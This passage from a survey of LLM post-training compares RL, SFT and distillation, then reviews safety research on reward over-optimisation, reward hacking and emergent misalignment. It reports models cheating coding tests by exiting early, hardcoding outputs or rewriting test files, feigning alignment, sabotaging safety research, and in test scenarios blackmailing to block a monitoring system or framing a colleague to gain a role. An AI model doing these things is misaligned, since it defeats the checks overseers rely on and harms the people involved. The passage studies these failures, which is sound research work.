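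*Micius-Flash* (2026) is the closest to a counterexample. Its developers trained four specialist models for semiconductor engineering with SFT alone, then merged them with on-policy distillation. No post-training stage used a correctness reward, which shows that a developer can build a specialised model without one.

| Model | Job of RL | Job of SFT or rejection sampling | Job of on-policy distillation |
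|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Trains each specialist | Prepares each specialist for RL | Merges more than ten specialists |
| GLM-5 | Trains reasoning, agent and general skills in turn | Prepares the model, partly on data from RL specialists | Restores lost skills at the end |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Two stages before distillation and four after | Prepares the model; also supplies the mathematics teacher | Restores lost skills midway |
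| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Develops reasoning, then sharpens precision | Carries reasoning from the first RL stage to the second | None; merges parameters instead |
| Micius-Flash | None | Trains four specialists | Merges them |

### A comparison inside a recipe

Xiaomi's recipe for its MiMo models resembles DeepSeek's, and the team tested it against alternatives. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with one SFT version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and used RL to train three specialists, one each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They then compared ways of combining all three skills in one model. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method kept, averaged over the domains.

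| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model (starting point) | 35.8% | 0% |
| RL on one domain after another | 47.8% | 78% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 45.8% | 82% |
| RL on all domains together | 48.8% | 88% |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 50.4% | 94% |
| Separate specialists | 51.2% | 100% |

Plain SFT on the specialists' responses kept more of the improvement than running RL on one domain after another. It slightly outperformed the specialist at following instructions but kept only 65% of the gain in software engineering, where tasks take many steps. The software engineering result is consistent with the earlier argument that fixed demonstrations are weakest when a model has to recover from its own mistakes, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

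Distillation's lead over mixed RL is also smaller than it looks. Most of it comes from software engineering, where the difference is 1.6 points, or eight of the benchmark's 500 problems. Distillation needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain to reach the specialists' level in instruction following and software, while mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 to come close. However, distillation's count leaves out the samples used to train the specialists. Its practical advantage may be organisational, since separate teams can train specialists in parallel and a failed run in one domain doesn't disturb the others.

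The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The merged model matched or beat its RL-trained teachers on five of seven benchmarks and fell 2.2 points short on IFBench. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the merging step as a form of on-policy RL, so whether Xiaomi replaced RL at the end of its pipeline depends partly on how RL is defined. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the developers of the next model, MiMo-V2.5, combined the teachers' scores with an outcome reward in this step so that no single teacher would limit the student.

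Every row of Xiaomi's table except the starting point depends on RL. The experiment can show how best to combine what models learn through RL, but it doesn't include specialists trained by repeated filtering.

### How the returns change with computing power

Closed laboratories publish much less about their recipes. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed a chart in which accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for RL. It later said that o3 had used about ten times as much training compute as o1. In July 2025, xAI said it had used roughly as much compute for RL on Grok 4 as for pretraining. These statements indicate that both companies invested heavily in RL, but outsiders can't check them, and none includes a comparison with another method.

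Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published the first large open study of such curves, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate on held-out mathematics problems with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ is the success rate before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and $B$ determines how sharply the curve rises.

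Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between them after 10,000 GPU-hours, with $B=1$. It scores 40% at that point and 56% after 100,000 GPU-hours. Another tenfold increase, to 1,000,000 GPU-hours, would bring it only to just under 60%.

The team used the curves to predict long runs from their early parts, including one of 100,000 GPU-hours. Many popular design choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A few changed the ceiling itself, such as calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, which raised it from 52% to 61%. A small difference between RL and a rival method in any one comparison could therefore easily come from such engineering details.

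The ceilings also mean that a developer can't improve a model indefinitely by extending one run on one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues compared RL recipes only with one another, so their study doesn't show where the curve for repeated filtering would level off.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that RL will scale well. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he argues that a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per response, while pretraining provides a signal at every token. For a 10,000-token response, RL gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and the figure shrinks as tasks get longer. He estimates that RL yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

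Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compares the slopes in OpenAI's charts, which plot compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose about half as fast with RL compute as with the compute used to answer each question. Matching the effect of 100 times more compute per answer would therefore take 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord estimates that a gain the size of the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more RL compute. RL was cheap to expand while it was a tiny part of the training budget, but once it costs as much as pretraining, each further tenfold increase is very expensive.

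One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns wording and incidental facts, while a single bit about whether a proof works may bear directly on the skill the developer wants. The token measurements described earlier support this, since a few percent of the tokens accounted for most of the gain from RL. The slopes also come from a few published charts, for one family of models and one competition, and a better algorithm or better problems could change them. Ord accepts that RL also teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning, though this makes every answer more expensive for users.

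His argument favours methods with a richer signal, such as distillation. It gives no advantage to filtered fine-tuning, which relies on the same one-bit scores and discards the failures. The 2026 recipes are consistent with his argument in one respect, since developers use RL to discover a skill once and then use token-by-token scores to move it into the final model.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describing RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may write for minutes and try several approaches, some of them wrong, but it gets only one score at the end. If the attempt succeeds, the algorithm makes every token in it more likely, including the mistakes. A person would review the attempt and work out which parts had helped. Scoring each step could solve this, but Karpathy said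 that developers have no reliable way to automate it, because a model can learn to get high scores from a judge model without doing the task well.

The noise he describes partly averages out. A wrong turn that usually leads to failure appears mostly in failed attempts, so RL makes it less likely. But averaging requires many samples, which takes a lot of compute when each attempt is long. Excluding mistakes from the SFT loss, as GLM-5 does, deals with part of the problem, and so does scoring each token, as in on-policy distillation.

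Karpathy called RL "terrible" but didn't conclude that developers should return to imitation. He said that what came before RL was much worse, and he expects better algorithms for learning from experience to eventually replace RL.

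## Reward exploitation and other safety effects

Karpathy warned that a model can get high scores from a judge without doing the task well, and this is also the main safety objection to RL. But the simpler methods rely on the same scorers or the same human comparisons, so replacing RL with one of them makes a model safer only if the model then exploits mistakes in those scores or comparisons less.

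### Over-optimisation

As training pushes a learned reward up, the true quality of the responses usually rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this pattern, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It ranked 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the rankings. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

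The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The team fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The gain climbs faster at first when $\alpha$ is larger and starts to fall sooner when $\beta$ is larger. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and is back to zero at 16, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

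Best-of-n can't drift far unless $n$ is enormous. Rank each response by $u$, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is about 3.2 nats for $n=64$ (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and only 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$. The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers had long treated it as exact. With only two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The formula is nearly exact when $n$ is not too large and every possible response is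 very unlikely, as with long free-form text.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the best of 64 responses has the same limit, provided that the model matches the distribution of those responses exactly. Repeated rounds raise the limit. Taking the best of 64 samples from a policy that already produces best-of-64 responses is equivalent to taking the best of 4,096 from the original policy, which allows a KL divergence of 7.3 nats from that policy.

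### Comparing methods fairly

RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and its decline also began at a higher divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, where RL looks both less effective and less prone to over-optimisation, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. RL started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold score at its peak.

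Best-of-n therefore doesn't seem safer than RL when both reach the same reward. It is safer in practice mainly because it usually stops sooner, and a developer can also stop an RL run early. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, though the team cautions that this could depend heavily on the settings.

Their formula also suggests that collecting new comparisons during RL would help. If a run consists of $k$ equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, the predicted gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that the fitted constants stay the same and that the distances $d$ add up, neither of which the team tested.

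DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of regularisation. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Runs with weak regularisation often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The main exception was the 6.9B model trained with IPO, whose win rate declined little or not at all.

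The RL formula above also fitted these win rates well. A likely cause is that the DPO loss constrains only the responses in its pairs, as described earlier. A DPO model's loss and its accuracy at ranking preference pairs, the usual training statistics, had little relation to the quality of its summaries. A developer therefore has to judge the model's responses throughout training to know when to stop.

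These results contradict a claim in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) that DPO avoids reward over-optimisation because it trains without a reward model. In that paper's tests based on Alpaca-7B, PPO did worse than DPO, which the paper attributes to severe over-optimisation. This is a drawback of PPO in one set-up, but the earlier experiments on code showed how much PPO depends on its settings.

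The most recent measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They studied how far a policy should move when the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their theoretical model, no policy can gain more than roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. The bound covers any policy that learns from those comparisons, with or without a reward model, so within this model switching from RL to DPO can't raise the ceiling. Extra comparisons raise it very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 would add about 40%.

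They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ in almost the same way for best-of-n and for an idealised form of KL-penalised RL. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the formula explained 99% of the variation for both methods, although plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well.

The idealised RL only reweighted 8,192 responses that the reference model had already written for each prompt. Real RL might produce strange responses outside that set, where a learned reward is least reliable. Both this study and the 2022 one also used best-of-n to choose responses without fine-tuning a model on them. Neither experiment therefore shows or rules out that filtered SFT over-optimises less than RL at equal reward.

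### When models learn to cheat

A flawed correctness check can do more damage than a flawed reward model, because the policy may learn to cheat deliberately. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat during RL on coding tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how the misbehaviour in that study spread well beyond code, with the models pretending to be aligned, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tested was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats on the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't follow.

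Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GRPO. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. The prompt hinted at these exploits. They then measured wider misbehaviour with simulated conversations and two office scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it, and another where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

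Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these tests, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. Fixing the loopholes prevented the problem, and so did inoculation prompting. In this experiment, the harm came from RL with an exploitable scorer, since the same RL algorithm with sound tests didn't cause it. Inoculation may be less dependable than this result suggests, because another replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from it.

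A supervised version of the remedy failed. Before RL, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but became more misaligned after RL than models trained without the documents. Combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents, against 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

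### Misbehaviour from supervised fine-tuning

SFT can cause broad misbehaviour without RL or a reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used SFT to train models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't cause the effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for teaching purposes.

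Further SFT can hide this damage without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the bad data with good data or trained on good data afterwards. They then asked the same kinds of question in ordinary form and in a form that resembled the training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the training data |
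|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | at most 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | at most 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

For models trained on insecure code, a resemblance as slight as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string was enough. The last row also qualifies the original finding that a teaching context makes insecure code harmless, although GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect.

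Training a model on its own responses, as RL does, reduced misalignment in some experiments. Researchers had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with SFT. When the same prompt appeared in later tests, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. In a similar experiment, using the model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Keeping the trained model close to the original may limit the damage from bad data, but these results don't show that it does so reliably.

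### Why filtering keeps exploits

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can reinforce exploits even though it trains only on responses that pass a check, because a flawed check passes exploits too. For a single step on fresh samples, it makes the same update as the plain policy gradient, so both methods reinforce a successful exploit equally.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does. Exploits then make up about 1% of the responses that pass the filter on a problem the model solves honestly 80% of the time, but half of them on a problem it solves honestly 1% of the time. Giving hard problems more weight might otherwise help filtering catch up with RL, but it would therefore also give exploits more weight. GRPO has the same weakness, since the only passing response in a group of ten gets an advantage of +3 whether or not it is honest.

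Repeated filtering makes exploits more common. If exploits always pass and honest attempts pass half the time, each round doubles the odds of cheating. The cheating rate rises from 1% to 2% after one round and to 56% after seven, assuming the model fits each batch exactly. Raising $n$ in best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that it increases both the score and the risk of reward hacking. A single round of filtering is safer mostly because it applies less selection pressure.

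Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the process in *Countdown-Code*, where a model solves the Countdown number puzzle but can also edit the file that tests its answer. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes used when it couldn't solve the puzzle.

After SFT on this set, the smaller models almost never cheated. When the team then ran GRPO with the same flawed test, most of them learned to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems with greedy decoding, although RL alone had not taught it to. Of eight models trained with RL alone, only two learned to exploit the test. Llama 3.1 8B resisted even after SFT on the contaminated data.

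The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test so that it always passed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to cheat from RL alone, changed the target number instead. Although the habit came partly from the examples, a developer who checked only the SFT model would have seen almost no cheating.

A fixed data set still has the advantage that developers can inspect it before training. In this case, a correct arithmetic check could have removed all of the roughly 190 exploits. But inspection helps only if someone runs a better check than the one that selected the data.

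### Imitation and correction

A broader argument for SFT is that a model trained to imitate people should stay close to human behaviour, whereas RL can reward behaviour that nobody would have demonstrated. This argument is mostly an inference about what imitation does, and it assumes that people wrote the examples. But much of today's SFT data comes from other models, many of them trained with RL, and the exploits in *Countdown-Code* came from such a model.

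The argument that imitation is safer also assumes that a model generalises from examples as a person would. In experiments, models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes praised Nazis as well, although many programmers write insecure code without holding such views. Imitating carefully chosen human data may still be safer, but these experiments show that a model can copy its examples accurately and behave very differently on other tasks.

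The argument for RL is that demonstrations of good behaviour can't directly discourage faults that appear only in the model's own responses. In the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, PPO and iterative DPO both made almost every response safe, so the correction didn't require RL. Both methods needed a scorer for new responses, however, and they can't correct faults that the scorer doesn't detect.

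Correction through RL can also leave problems hidden. After the Anthropic team's models learned to cheat, the team tried to repair them with ordinary RLHF. According to Dubiński and colleagues, one of the repaired models still misbehaved in some contexts, much as GPT-4o did after SFT on 10,000 good conversations. After either kind of repair, developers need to test the model on prompts that resemble the tasks where it learned the bad behaviour, because ordinary chat questions may not reveal it.
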